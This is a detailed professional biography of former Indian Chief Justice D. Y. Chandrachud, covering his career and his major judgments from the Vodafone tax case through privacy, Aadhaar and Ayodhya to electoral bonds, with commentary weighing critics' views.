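# D. Y. Chandrachud: a professional biography of India's 50th Chief Justice

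## Education, legal practice and the high courts, 1979 to 2016

Dhananjaya Yeshwant Chandrachud (born 11 November 1959) is a retired Indian judge who was the 50th Chief Justice of India, the head of the Supreme Court and of the country's judiciary, from 9 November 2022 to 10 November 2024. He was a judge for 24 years, spending more than thirteen at the Bombay High Court, two and a half as Chief Justice of the Allahabad High Court and eight and a half at the Supreme Court. He wrote the leading opinion in the 2017 case that recognised a constitutional right to privacy and directed much of the work of computerising India's courts.

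India's courts form a single hierarchy. District courts try most civil and criminal cases. Above them are 25 high courts, each serving a state or a group of states. The high courts hear appeals from the district courts, and anyone who believes that a public authority has broken the law can also file a writ petition directly with them. The Supreme Court in Delhi, which has up to 34 judges, hears appeals from the high courts. High court judges come from both the district courts and the practising bar, and they retire at 62. Most Supreme Court judges have served in a high court first, and they retire at 65. The President appoints judges to both levels on the recommendation of the collegium, a group of senior Supreme Court judges led by the Chief Justice. By convention the most senior judge of the Supreme Court becomes Chief Justice of India, so a lawyer who joins a high court young, as Chandrachud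 did at 40, has a far better chance of becoming Chief Justice than an equally able one who joins at 50.

### Education

Chandrachud took an honours degree in economics and mathematics at St. Stephen's College, Delhi, in 1979 and meant to become an economist. He had enrolled at the Delhi School of Economics, but law classes at Delhi University began earlier, so he attended some while he waited. He stayed in law and therefore calls himself an "accidental lawyer", according to Harvard Law School's profile of its former student. He finished his law degree at the university's Campus Law Centre in 1982.

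His father, Y. V. Chandrachud, was Chief Justice of India from 1978 to 1985, longer than anyone before or since. He encouraged his son to study abroad, because the family surname might give him an unfair advantage if he started practice in India. As a Supreme Court judge, D. Y. Chandrachud later overruled some of his father's judgments.

Chandrachud went to Harvard on an Inlaks scholarship, an award for Indians studying overseas, and earned an LLM, a master's degree in law, in 1983. According to Supreme Court Observer's profile *D.Y. Chandrachud*, he also won the Joseph H. Beale prize for the highest marks in conflict of laws, the study of which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. He stayed on for an SJD, a research doctorate in law, which he received in 1986. His thesis was on affirmative action, or policies that favour disadvantaged groups. In India these mostly take the form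 of reserved places in colleges, government jobs and legislatures. He concluded that a society can use such policies and still be strongly committed to meritocracy.

He then worked at Sullivan & Cromwell, an American law firm, when few such firms employed lawyers from India. By the time he returned home, his father had retired. He told Harvard Law School that he therefore had to stand on his "own feet", and that this made success harder and more satisfying. This is partly true, since no judge in India now answered to his father, but the surname was still famous at the bar.

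### At the Bombay bar

Chandrachud had his own practice, mainly in the Bombay High Court, and taught comparative constitutional law at the University of Bombay as a visiting professor from 1988 to 1997. The Allahabad High Court's official profile, *Hon'ble Dr. Justice Dhananjaya Yashwant Chandrachud (CJ)*, lists the Reserve Bank of India, port trusts, municipal corporations and universities among his clients. In June 1998, when he was 38, the Bombay High Court made him a senior advocate, a rank that courts confer on leading barristers and seldom on anyone under 40. The same year he became an Additional Solicitor General, one of the law officers who argue the central government's cases, and held that post until he became a judge.

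In the 1997 Bombay High Court case *Mx Of Bombay Indian Inhabitant vs M/S. Zy And Another*, Chandrachud represented a public corporation against a labourer who had lost his work there because he had HIV. Justice V. P. Tipnis's judgment records that Anand Grover argued for the labourer and "Dr. Chandrachud" for the corporation. Supreme Court Observer, which traces Chandrachud's interest in social causes to his time as an advocate, gives the case as its first example but wrongly says he represented the labourer. The mistake may have begun with the Allahabad profile, which lists the rights of HIV-positive workers among the subjects of his cases without mentioning which side he took.

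The labourer, whom the court allowed to sue as "MX" to protect him from stigma, had loaded drums onto trucks at the corporation's Trombay terminal since 1986 as a casual worker, called in when there was work. In 1993 a few permanent posts opened and the corporation sent him for a medical examination, where he tested positive for HIV. A hospital doctor certified him fit for duty. A state health official wrote to the corporation that he would probably have no symptoms for eight to ten years and posed no risk to his colleagues. The corporation had already struck him off its list in February 1994 under internal circulars that ruled out anyone who tested positive, and it did not take him back.

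Chandrachud conceded that the issue was of great public importance and that people with HIV needed all possible understanding. He mainly argued that an employer may ask more of someone entering a permanent job than of someone already in one. When an employer dismisses an existing worker for ill health, the legal test is whether the illness stops him doing his work. But a new permanent employee may serve for decades, and an employer could fairly decline someone whose health was certain to fail during that time. Chandrachud added that the examination covered several diseases, not just HIV. He said that the wisdom of such testing was a matter of policy, and that judges should review how a public body reaches its decisions, not their merits.

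Tipnis and his colleague, Justice D. K. Trivedi, held that medical fitness has to relate to the job and to any danger the person poses at work, and that an employer must examine each case separately. They found that a rule excluding everyone with HIV, whether or not they could do the work, violated the constitutional guarantees of equality and of life, which Indian courts read as including a right to livelihood. They also rejected the argument about length of service, saying that a public corporation could not take a "ruthless and inhuman stand" and hire only people sure to last until retirement. They quashed the rule, put MX back on the casual list, told the corporation to consider him again for a permanent post and awarded him 40,000 rupees in back pay.

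So Chandrachud lost the case that Supreme Court Observer cites to his credit. The brief fits the rest of his practice, in which public bodies were regular clients. Because an advocate argues his client's position, the case is not evidence of what he personally thought of the rule, or early evidence of the views on dignity and equality that he later expressed as a judge.

### The Bombay High Court and the Vodafone case

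Chandrachud became a judge of the Bombay High Court on 29 March 2000. His best-known judgment there was about tax, and the Supreme Court reversed it.

In February 2007 the British telephone group Vodafone agreed to buy control of Hutchison Essar, one of India's largest mobile operators, from the Hong Kong group Hutchison. Hutchison held its roughly 67 per cent interest through a chain of some fifteen offshore companies and options to acquire its Indian partners' holdings. Vodafone's Dutch subsidiary bought the only share in one company in the chain, CGP Investments, which was registered in the Cayman Islands. *The Vodafone Tax Dispute* (Ostwal and Solanki, 2010) puts the deal at $11.2 billion, while the later Supreme Court judgment, *Vodafone International Holdings B.V. versus Union of India & Anr*, gives $11.08 billion.

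A foreign seller who profits from an asset in India owes Indian capital gains tax, and the law requires the buyer to withhold that tax from the price and pay it to the government. Vodafone withheld nothing because, in its view, one foreign company had bought a Cayman share from another and India had no claim. The tax department treated Vodafone as a defaulter for around 12,000 crore rupees (120 billion). *Indian court upholds big tax bill against Vodafone* (Kinetz, 2010) reported an estimate of $2.6 billion on the day of the ruling. After earlier litigation, the Supreme Court had told the department to decide first whether it had jurisdiction. The department decided in May 2010 that it did, and Vodafone asked the Bombay High Court to quash that decision.

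Chandrachud and Justice Devadhar dismissed Vodafone's petition on 8 September 2010. They gave judgment by video link, with Chandrachud in Mumbai and Devadhar in Nagpur. According to a contemporary summary, *Vodafone International Holdings B.V. vs. UOI (Bombay High Court)* (2010), this was the first time an Indian court had delivered a tax judgment that way.

Much of the judgment favours Vodafone, although the company lost. Chandrachud accepted that people may arrange their affairs to avoid tax and that tax officers can disregard a transaction only if it is a sham. He also accepted that control of a company is not an asset separate from the shares that confer it, and that this tax applies only if the asset sold is in India.

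Chandrachud then examined the documents. Vodafone and Hutchison had told stock exchanges, the press and the Indian board that approved foreign investments that the deal was for a controlling interest in Hutchison Essar. The seller had proposed including the Cayman company only after Vodafone's advisers had begun their checks on the business. The price also covered things that the single share could not transfer by itself: use of the Hutch brand in India, Hutchison's promise not to compete there, loans to the business, and the options over the Indian partners' holdings. Chandrachud held that these rights were capital assets in themselves and that the income from giving them up had its source in India. He wrote that it would be "simplistic" to suppose that the companies had completed their deal merely by transferring one share in the Cayman Islands. The sale therefore had enough connection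 with India, or "nexus", for the tax officers to proceed. He left the officers to divide the price, since part of it might relate to things outside India.

The ruling immediately divided tax specialists. The next day, Niranjan (2010) argued in *Some Thoughts on the Vodafone Judgment* that Chandrachud had confused the purpose of the deal with its legal nature. Chandrachud had defined a sham as a transaction in which the parties pretend to do one thing and actually do another. Niranjan accepted that Vodafone wanted the Indian business, but argued that the deal did not meet this definition because the parties really did intend to buy and sell a share. If India wished to tax such sales, Niranjan wrote, the legislature could pass a rule against avoidance, but a court could not invent one. Ostwal and Solanki, both chartered accountants, defended the judgment on narrow grounds. They argued that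 Chandrachud had found that these particular contracts sold a package of Indian rights through the sale of the share, and had not held that India may tax every sale of a foreign company with underlying Indian assets.

On 20 January 2012 the Supreme Court took a position close to Niranjan's. Chief Justice S. H. Kapadia, writing for himself and one colleague, started from the wording of the Income Tax Act, which taxed the transfer of a capital asset situated in India but did not mention indirect transfers. He held that judges could not add the word "indirect". He also held that a share is located where the company is incorporated and where its transfer takes place, which for CGP meant the Cayman Islands. A pending bill proposed to tax this sort of sale, and Kapadia thought this suggested that the existing law did not.

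The Supreme Court of India also objected to splitting the deal into separate rights. The parties had agreed a lump sum for an entire business and had not priced the brand or the options separately. Hutchison had not set up its chain of companies to escape tax on this sale. The structure dated from 1994, and between 2002 and 2007 Hutchison had paid between 3 crore and 250 crore rupees a year in Indian income tax. The third judge, K. S. Radhakrishnan, agreed in a separate opinion and called the demand "capital punishment for capital investment".

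Kapadia's reading is easier to reconcile with the statute. Chandrachud had already accepted that control was not a separate asset, and several of the rights on his list were little more than practical means of exercising it. The brand licence and the promise not to compete are harder to describe that way, and they are the strongest part of his reasoning.

Parliament responded with the Finance Act of 2012, which declared, retroactively to 1962, that a share in a foreign company counts as located in India if its value comes substantially from assets there. In 2021, Parliament gave up the resulting tax claims on sales made before 28 May 2012, provided the companies dropped their own legal proceedings.

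Chandrachud has also spoken about what he learned from Justice Ranjana Desai, a colleague in Bombay with whom he heard criminal cases. He admits that as a new judge he took a "straight-jacketed" approach, and he credits Desai with giving him the "necessary feminist perspective" on crimes against women, which led him to consider social realities when applying the law. Supreme Court Observer illustrates this change with his 2021 ruling on the careers of women army officers, but that came long afterwards. A judge's memory of his own improvement is also not strong evidence, though he did name the colleague and admit the fault.

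### Chief Justice at Allahabad

On 31 October 2013 Chandrachud became chief justice of the Allahabad High Court, which serves Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The chief justice of a high court hears cases, runs the court and supervises the district courts below it. Govind Mathur, who held the same office from November 2018, wrote a tribute in The Week when Chandrachud took charge of the Supreme Court. It said that judges and lawyers were still talking about Chandrachud's working style when Mathur arrived at Allahabad. Mathur credited him with digitising the court's records on a large scale and with effective orders in public-interest cases (which citizens may bring on behalf of others), including litigation over cleaning the Ganges.

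Mathur also credited him with checking lawyers' strikes, and more evidence is available on this point. When a bar association in Uttar Pradesh calls a boycott, its members stay away, hearings stop, and people who have travelled to court for their cases go home. *Strikes in UP Courts* (Dhakarey, 2015) reports that a young lawyer was killed on the premises of the Allahabad district court in March 2015, and that disorder followed in courts across the state. The disorder reached the High Court on 23 March. The next day Chandrachud sat with six other judges, an unusually large bench for a high court, and took up the matter without waiting for anyone to file a case.

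The seven judges sent notices to the bar associations in all 75 districts of the state. They relied on a 2003 Supreme Court decision, *Ex-Capt. Harish Uppal v. Union of India*, which held that lawyers have no right to strike, even for a token period, except in the rarest cases where the dignity or independence of the bar or the bench is at stake. According to SCC Online's *Seven judge bench suo moto issued notices to Bar Associations for striking* (2015), the order made office-bearers personally liable if they convened a meeting to consider a strike. The judges told the leaders of the two lawyers' associations at the High Court to identify those behind the disruption of 23 March, and asked district judges to report on advocates responsible for long strikes.

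They also dealt with the fear behind the unrest. The order called for a roll of advocates in each district court, so that outsiders could not walk in dressed as lawyers. It also called for biometric cards, cameras in the corridors and a ban on weapons for everyone except security staff. Mandhani (2015) reports in *Is Right to Practice available to a person convicted of an offence* that the bench considered whether a convicted person may practise law.

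This firm response did not end the strikes. In 2023 another seven-judge bench of the same court found lawyers' leaders in Kanpur provisionally in contempt for a strike that had paralysed the district's courts since 16 March, according to SCC Online's *Agitating lawyers indulged in using abusive language against the entire district judiciary* (2023). In May 2026 lawyers in Lucknow stayed away for eight days, and the High Court again ruled that they had no right to strike, according to LatestLaws' *HC declares Lucknow advocates 8 day strike illegal*. The law had been clear since 2003, but the court had no way to make bar associations obey it after the judges who gave the order had moved on.

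His last public dispute in Allahabad was with the state government over the appointment of the Lokayukta, the ombudsman who investigates corruption in a state. In Uttar Pradesh the chief minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice of the High Court choose a candidate, and for months they had failed to agree. At a meeting on 15 December 2015, Chandrachud objected to Virendra Singh, a retired High Court judge, but the government still included Singh in a list of five names it gave the Supreme Court. On 16 December the Supreme Court, tired of the delay, appointed Singh itself, using its extraordinary power under Article 142 of the Constitution to do "complete justice".

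Chandrachud wrote to the state's governor, Ram Naik, within a day. According to an agency report carried by Rediff (2015), he complained that the government had sent Singh's name and had not told the Supreme Court how close the three selectors had come to agreeing on A. N. Mittal, a sitting judge. A journalist challenged the appointment, and the Supreme Court held a special hearing on a holiday. NDTV reported that the judges asked how Singh's name had come before the court when the chief justice had specifically objected to it. One of those judges was U. U. Lalit, whom Chandrachud would succeed as Chief Justice of India seven years later. The government agreed to postpone the swearing-in.

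By 20 January 2016 the Supreme Court was saying openly that it had been "misled" (The Hans India, 2016). Eight days later Justices Ranjan Gogoi and Prafulla Pant withdrew their order and appointed another retired judge, Sanjay Misra. The Hindu attributed the reversal to Chandrachud's objections. He was only one of three people involved in the selection, but he prevailed because he put his objection in writing quickly, while the appointment could still be undone. He joined the Supreme Court on 13 May 2016.

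## Supreme Court judge, 2016 to 2022

Two or three judges hear most Supreme Court cases, and a Constitution Bench of five or more decides substantial questions about the Constitution. A judge who agrees with the result for different reasons can write a concurring opinion, and one who disagrees can write a dissent. Supreme Court Observer counts 612 judgments that Chandrachud wrote in his eight years at the court. Only a tenth were constitutional, but his reputation, good and bad, comes mostly from them. Criminal cases and public employment disputes made up nearly a third.

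### Privacy and the emergency-era ruling

The privacy case arose from a challenge to Aadhaar, a government scheme that gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, challenged the scheme in 2012. The government replied that the Constitution does not protect privacy. The text never mentions it, and benches of eight judges in 1954 and six in 1962 had denied that such a right existed. Only a larger bench could overrule them, so nine judges took up the question.

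On 24 August 2017 all nine judges held that the right to privacy exists. They signed a short order, published by the American digital rights group EFF, that calls privacy "an intrinsic part of the right to life and personal liberty". The judges wrote six opinions. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment of the Court in Plain English (I)*, Chandrachud wrote one for himself and Justices Khehar, Agarwal and Nazeer, and the other five judges each wrote their own. Chandrachud's opinion was for only four of the nine judges, though people often call it the majority opinion. A point in it binds later courts only if at least one of the other five judges agreed with that point.

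Chandrachud argued that people have dignity partly because they decide for themselves how to live, which requires some part of life that others may not enter, such as the body, the home, marriage or sexual orientation. "Dignity cannot exist without privacy," he wrote. He saw no need for a separate privacy clause, because the Constitution already guarantees life and liberty and he thought neither was worth much without privacy. The government had also argued that privacy mattered little to people who lacked food. He answered that the poor need civil liberties too, and that rulers had long used this argument to excuse serious abuses.

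The state may intrude on privacy only if it acts under a law, pursues a legitimate aim and uses means proportionate to that aim. Chandrachud's examples of legitimate aims included protecting national security, investigating crime and preventing the waste of welfare money. Preventing waste was the government's main argument for Aadhaar, so the ruling did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. He also said little about how judges should assess proportionality, and a year later he and his colleagues assessed it very differently from one another.

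He treated control over personal data as part of the right to privacy, and he worried about companies as well as the state. A firm can build a detailed profile of someone by combining thousands of purchases, searches and taxi rides that each reveal little. He urged the government to create a data protection regime and left it to write the rules. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023.

In the same opinion he overruled *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, probably the most criticised decision in the court's history. Indira Gandhi's government had declared an emergency in June 1975 and jailed opponents without trial. A presidential order then suspended the right to ask a court to enforce Article 21, the guarantee of life and personal liberty. Detainees still filed habeas corpus petitions, which oblige the state to justify holding a person, and several high courts agreed to hear them.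 In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that no detainee could bring such a petition while the order lasted, even if the detention was illegal or malicious. The majority reasoned that Article 21 was the only source of the right to liberty, so courts could not enforce that right while the article was suspended from enforcement. Y. V. Chandrachud was in the majority. H. R. Khanna dissented, and the government later passed him over for Chief Justice.

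The younger Chandrachud called all four majority opinions "seriously flawed". He reasoned that the rights to life and liberty exist before any constitution, which only recognises them. This mattered in the privacy case because the government was again arguing that people have only the rights the text spells out. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul agreed in a separate opinion, so a majority of the bench supported the overruling. The overruling had little practical effect, because Parliament had amended the Constitution in 1978 so that no emergency can suspend the enforcement of Article 21.

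### The Aadhaar dissent

A five-judge bench decided the challenge to Aadhaar itself on 26 September 2018. By then the scheme covered more than a billion people, and a 2016 Act allowed the government to require an Aadhaar number from anyone claiming a subsidy or benefit. At a ration shop, for example, customers press a finger on a device that checks their fingerprint against a central database.

Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for three judges in the Aadhaar case and Justice Ashok Bhushan concurred, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*. They upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and income tax but struck down the rules that forced people to link it to bank accounts and mobile phones. They also barred private companies from demanding it under the Aadhaar Act. Chandrachud, the only dissenter, would have struck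 down the whole Act.

Chandrachud objected mainly to the way Parliament had passed the Aadhaar Act. An ordinary bill needs the approval of both houses, and in 2016 the government had no majority in the upper house. It presented the bill as a money bill, which the upper house can suggest changes to but cannot block. Article 110 of the Constitution defines a money bill as one containing only provisions on taxes, borrowing, public spending and matters incidental to them. The majority thought the bill qualified because its central section dealt with benefits paid from public funds. Chandrachud stressed the word "only", because the Act also set up an authority, governed the collection of biometric data, created criminal offences and allowed uses unrelated to benefits. He held that courts could review the Speaker's certification of the bill as a money bill, and that bypassing the upper house was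 a fraud on the Constitution.

His reading fit the text better than the majority's, which other judges soon doubted. In November 2019 another Constitution Bench, in *Rojer Mathew v. South Indian Bank*, sent the question of what counts as a money bill to a larger bench. When the court refused in January 2021 to reopen the Aadhaar judgment, Chandrachud again dissented alone, saying the court should wait for the larger bench to rule. That bench had still not heard the question when he retired.

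The rest of the dissent applied the test from the privacy case. Chandrachud found that the government had not shown why less intrusive identification would fail, and that no independent regulator oversaw the authority running the database. He also considered the people whose fingerprints the machines failed to match. Age and manual labour wear down fingerprints, and the government's own *Economic Survey* for 2016–17 had cited estimates of failed matches as high as 49 per cent in Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan. The majority relied on the authority's far lower figures and on its assurance that people could prove their identity in other ways. Chandrachud did not think a low average failure rate resolved the problem, because families whose scans failed could still be refused grain.

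### Equality

He wrote in three other major constitutional cases that September. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, which dates from 1860, punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature". The Supreme Court had upheld it in 2013, and Chandrachud had already criticised that decision in the privacy case, although Section 377 was not at issue there. On 6 September 2018 a five-judge bench unanimously ended its use against consenting adults. In his concurring opinion, as Supreme Court Observer summarises it, he called the section an "anachronistic colonial law" and its removal only a first step. He considered the harm it did in practice to gay and transgender people and the stereotypes about men and women behind it, although the government could argue that it banned certain acts and singled out no one.

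In the adultery case, *Joseph Shine v. Union of India*, Chandrachud again rejected a ruling by his father. Under Section 497, a man committed a crime if he slept with another man's wife without the husband's consent. The law treated only the husband as the injured party, and a wife could prosecute neither her husband nor his lover. Y. V. Chandrachud had upheld the section in 1985, reasoning in part that the man is commonly seen as the seducer. On 27 September 2018, his son joined four colleagues in striking it down. He argued that if a husband's consent makes the act lawful, the offence protects the husband's control over his wife and has little to do with fidelity.

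The next day the court opened the Sabarimala temple in Kerala to women aged 10 to 50, whom the temple had kept out because its deity is celibate. Four judges agreed on the result, but only Chandrachud relied on Article 17, which abolishes untouchability. He reasoned that the exclusion treated menstruating women as impure, and that ideas of purity also sustained untouchability. Justice Indu Malhotra, the only woman on the bench, dissented. She read Article 17 as a ban on caste exclusion and thought judges should not test religious practices for rationality. Her reading fits the article's history better. Chandrachud gave a reason for broadening the article, but his reasoning could reach many religious customs, and he did not say clearly where it would stop. In November 2019 a majority referred the wider questions about religion and equality to a larger bench, over his dissent.

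His two rulings on women army officers show his approach to equality in more detail. Until February 2020, women could hold only short service commissions in most branches of the army. These lasted 10 or 14 years, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SCO Explains*, whereas men could obtain a permanent commission and serve until retirement age. The government defended the difference by citing women's physique and family duties, and by arguing that soldiers from villages might not accept a woman in command. In *Secretary, Ministry of Defence v. Babita Puniya* (2020), Chandrachud and Justice Ajay Rastogi rejected these reasons as stereotypes and ordered the army to consider serving women for permanent commissions.

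The army then assessed 615 eligible women, according to Bhatia (2021), in *Lt. Col. Nitisha vs Union of India*. It applied the same standards as it did to men, and Supreme Court Observer's *Court Recognises Indirect Discrimination & Strikes Down Army’s Gender Discriminatory Promotion Practices* reports that 86 women went back to court. Chandrachud's judgment of March 2021 explains how identical standards could still be unfair:

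- The army required the top medical grade, known as SHAPE-1. Men had faced this test in their fifth or tenth year of service, usually when they were young. Many of the women had long passed that point because the army had refused to consider them at the time, and they now had to meet a young officer's standard in middle age. Men who already had permanent commissions could fall below SHAPE-1 and stay.
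- It also relied on confidential reports from the women's early years. Their superiors had written these when women had no prospect of a permanent career, so neither the superiors nor the women had much reason to treat the reports as evidence for one. The army ignored much of what the women had achieved since.
- Finally, it compared each woman with the lowest-ranked man who had won a permanent commission in the corresponding batch. Men had competed for a limited number of places, but no such limit applied to these women, so the comparison served no purpose.

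None of these rules mentions sex, and Chandrachud did not need to find that the army meant any harm. He borrowed a test from the Supreme Court of Canada, under which judges ask whether a rule falls more heavily on one group and then whether it reinforces a disadvantage the group already has. An employer can still justify the rule, and LawStreet Journal quotes the passage in which he allows employers some deference but tells judges to examine their reasons closely and look for less discriminatory alternatives. He kept the medical standard but told the army to judge each woman's fitness as of her fifth or tenth year of service.

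The peer-reviewed note *Indirect discrimination and substantive equality in Nitisha* welcomes the result but argues that the reasoning does not fully match the judgment's own idea of equality and may create obstacles for later claimants. Women officers who had won permanent commissions soon had another complaint when they failed to make the list for promotion to colonel. The Supreme Court dealt with their case in *Nitisha and Others Versus Union of India and Others* (2023).

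### Judge Loya and the Bhima Koregaon arrests

In two 2018 cases, Chandrachud reached different conclusions about whether the Supreme Court should order an independent investigation. B. H. Loya, a trial judge in Mumbai, died in Nagpur in December 2014, apparently of a heart attack. He had been hearing a case about an alleged extrajudicial killing by police, and the accused included Amit Shah, then president of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party. Loya's successor discharged Shah later that month. In 2017 The Caravan magazine published relatives' suspicions about the death, but Loya's son said in January 2018 that the family had none.

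In April 2018 Chandrachud, writing for a three-judge bench, refused an inquiry into Loya's death. He relied mainly on written statements by four judges who had been with Loya in Nagpur and described a natural death. He saw no reason to doubt the judges, refused to let the petitioners' lawyers question them and criticised the petitions as an attack on the judiciary. The statements may well be true, but the judges had not given them under oath, and the purpose of an inquiry is to test such evidence.

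Chandrachud was much less trusting in September 2018, when he dissented in a case about the arrest of five activists. Police in Pune had arrested them, alleging that they were linked to violence at Bhima Koregaon that January and to a plot against Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The historian Romila Thapar and others asked for an independent team to investigate. The other two judges refused, saying that an accused person cannot choose the investigator. Chandrachud would have appointed a special team under the court's supervision. He thought the police had cast doubt on their own fairness by holding press conferences and releasing letters, supposedly written by the activists, while the case was before the courts.

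Later evidence appeared to support his caution. In 2021 Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics firm working for the defence, reported that a hacker had planted incriminating letters on the laptop of another defendant in the case. All five activists eventually got bail, the last in May 2024.

### Ayodhya

The case most closely associated with Chandrachud since his retirement is the dispute over 2.77 acres in Ayodhya, in Uttar Pradesh. The Babri Masjid, a sixteenth-century mosque, stood there, on the spot where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born. After riots in 1856–57 the British built a wall and railing that left the mosque in an inner courtyard and several Hindu places of worship in an outer one. On the night of 22 December 1949 a group of Hindus put idols under the mosque's central dome, and Muslims did not pray there again. A Hindu crowd demolished the mosque on 6 December 1992.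 In 2010 the Allahabad High Court divided the land among two Hindu parties and the Sunni Waqf Board, which looks after Muslim endowments.

On 9 November 2019 Chandrachud and four colleagues unanimously gave the whole disputed site in Ayodhya to the Hindu side for a temple and ordered the government to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque. Unusually, they did not say which of them had written the judgment.

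The Supreme Court of India (2019) first held that it could not hear claims arising from what Mughal rulers did to Hindu temples, and that ruins under the mosque gave nobody title to the land today. The Archaeological Survey of India had excavated the site and reported a large twelfth-century structure with 85 pillar bases. The judges accepted that the structure was probably Hindu. But the survey did not establish why it fell or whether anyone had demolished it to make way for the mosque, which was built about four centuries later.

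The remaining question was who had possessed the site after 1856. The judges found that Hindus had held the outer courtyard and worshipped there steadily. Possession of the inner courtyard was harder to decide. Muslims had never abandoned the mosque and had held Friday prayers there until 16 December 1949, but Hindus had contested their control. The judges noted that the Muslim parties had produced no evidence of prayer in the mosque for its first 325 years, while European travellers had described Hindu worship at the site. They treated the two courtyards as one property and concluded that the Hindu side had the better claim. They condemned the placing of the idols and the demolition as unlawful, and awarded the five acres under Article 142 as compensation.

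Critics have concentrated on the burden of proof. Scroll argued that the judges had required only the Muslim side to prove exclusive possession, although the Hindu parties could not prove it for the inner courtyard either. The India Forum's *The Ayodhya Verdict Dissected* (2020) made the same objection and added that a mosque is waqf, a permanent religious endowment that no court can exchange for other land. It also cited two archaeologists, observers for the Waqf Board, who thought the "pillar bases" were only heaps of broken brick. Amit Bindal's *“Complete Justice”?* examines what the judgment leaves out, including how court orders after 1949 let worship of the idols continue even though they had been installed wrongfully. Chowdhury, Ahmed and Al Mamun, in *Religious Equality and Secularism in India*, treat the case as part of a longer retreat from secularism that they date from the mid-1990s.

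The Singapore research institute ISAS (2019) was more sympathetic and stressed that the judges had refused to decide title on faith. They did refuse, so the charge that the judgment rests on faith alone is unfair. The objection about the burden of proof is much harder to answer. The judges accepted that the building was a mosque and that Muslims still prayed in it a week before the idols appeared. If Hindu challenges meant that Muslims did not possess the inner courtyard exclusively, Muslim prayer should have counted against the Hindu claim in the same way. The result depends on treating the courtyards as a single property, which let the strong Hindu claim to the outer one decide the inner one too. The judges reasoned that the British had built the railing to keep the peace, not to settle ownership. That is true, but it does not show that the two sides had equal control of the mosque.

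Chandrachud's own comments have made the judgment harder to defend. Shortly before he retired in 2024, he told an audience in Maharashtra that the case had been before him for three months and that "I sat before the deity and told him he needed to find a solution". Varadarajan (2024), in *Justice Chandrachud should not blame God for his own awful Ayodhya judgment*, took this as an admission about where the verdict came from. Chandrachud blamed social media for ignoring the setting of the speech, according to The Tribune's *I am a person of faith, respect all religions*. When the BBC asked him in February 2025 about having sought a solution from a deity, he called that account "completely erroneous", according to ThePrint's *One does not have to be an atheist*, and said that prayer helped him to be even-handed. Although a judge can pray about a case and still decide it on the evidence, the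 account Chandrachud called erroneous was close to his own words.

A bigger dispute followed in September 2025, when the journalist Sreenivasan Jain interviewed him for Newslaundry and The News Minute. Jain asked why Hindu parties had gained from illegal acts in the inner courtyard while Muslims had lost by leaving the outer one alone. Chandrachud replied by asking about "the fundamental act of desecration – the very erection of the mosque", as quoted in Scroll's *‘Erection of Babri Masjid was fundamental act of desecration’*. When Jain pointed out that the judges had found no proof of a demolished temple, Chandrachud said that the excavation had supplied "adequate evidence". He also said that history could "not at all" justify the mosque's demolition in 1992. The News Minute set his answer beside the passages of the judgment that contradict it, and Newslaundry's *Ayodhya, Gyanvapi, and Chandrachud’s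 controversies* (2025) described a habit of starting from a verdict and adding justifications that are not in it.

He responded the next day at a conference in Mumbai. According to The Federal's *Chandrachud gives clarification on ‘Babri Masjid desecration’ remark*, he said that people online had spliced parts of his answers together, that the bench had decided on evidence, and that most critics had not read the 1,045-page judgment. In the interview he had also argued that the Muslim side never proved adverse possession, the rule that long, open occupation can make someone the owner of another's land. The failure of that argument does not explain why the Hindu side won. The context of his remarks does not help him much either, because Jain had asked about the events of 1949 and Chandrachud himself brought up the building of the mosque, which the bench had ruled six years earlier was irrelevant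 to title.

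## Chief Justice of India, 2022 to 2024, and retirement

Chandrachud became Chief Justice on 9 November 2022 because he was the most senior judge left when U. U. Lalit retired. The last departure from the seniority convention came in 1977, when M. H. Beg took the post ahead of H. R. Khanna, according to LiveLaw's *The 51 Chief Justices of India (1950–2025)*.

Most Chief Justices take office shortly before they must retire at 65, so most terms are short. Lalit served 74 days, and Chandrachud's first two successors served about six months each. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Pendency in the Chandrachud Court*, only 14 of the first 50 Chief Justices served more than two years. Chandrachud passed that mark by two days. Lawyers therefore expected more of him than of a Chief Justice whose term was too short for a reform to take hold.

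The Chief Justice has one vote on a bench, like every other judge. The office matters because its holder leads the collegium, which chooses judges, and, as master of the roster, decides which judges hear each case.

### Appointments

The collegium for Supreme Court vacancies consists of the Chief Justice and the next four judges in seniority. The government can send a name back once. If the collegium repeats the recommendation, the court's rulings oblige the government to make the appointment, but they set no deadline, so ministers can block a candidate by doing nothing.

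Eighteen judges, none of them women, joined the Supreme Court during Chandrachud's term. Lalit's collegium had chosen one of them. Eight joined in his first 100 days, a pace that Business Standard's *SC takes steps towards reforms in first 100 days* described as relatively fast. Figures the Supreme Court released in May 2025 show that his collegium approved 170 of 303 candidates for the high courts, and that 29 approved names, including some from his successor's term, were still pending with the government.

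The best-known of the stalled candidates is Saurabh Kirpal, an openly gay advocate whom the collegium recommended for the Delhi High Court. In January 2023 Chandrachud and his colleagues repeated the recommendation and, unusually, published the government's objections, which concerned Kirpal's Swiss partner and his commitment to gay rights. They rejected both objections, but the government still did not appoint him.

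### Electoral bonds

From 2018 a person or company could buy an electoral bond from the State Bank of India and give it to a political party, which had 15 days to cash it. The scheme kept buyers' names from the public. Chandrachud described the legal changes behind it in *Association for Democratic Reforms & Anr. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024). Until 2017 a company could give parties no more than 7.5 per cent of its average net profit over three years, and had to name the recipients in its accounts. Parliament removed both rules and excused parties from recording or reporting what they received through bonds. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had objected beforehand that a bond could pass through several hands after the first buyer, which would help money launderers, and that donors could use cheques or electronic transfers instead.

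On 15 February 2024 five judges unanimously struck down the electoral bond scheme. Chandrachud wrote for four of them and Sanjiv Khanna reached the same result separately. The central holding, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Electoral Bonds Constitution Bench*, is that voters have a right to information about party funding as part of their freedom of expression. Chandrachud reasoned that Indians vote largely for parties, and that a large donor may get access to ministers or favourable policy in return. Voters who do not know who the donors are cannot judge whether this has happened.

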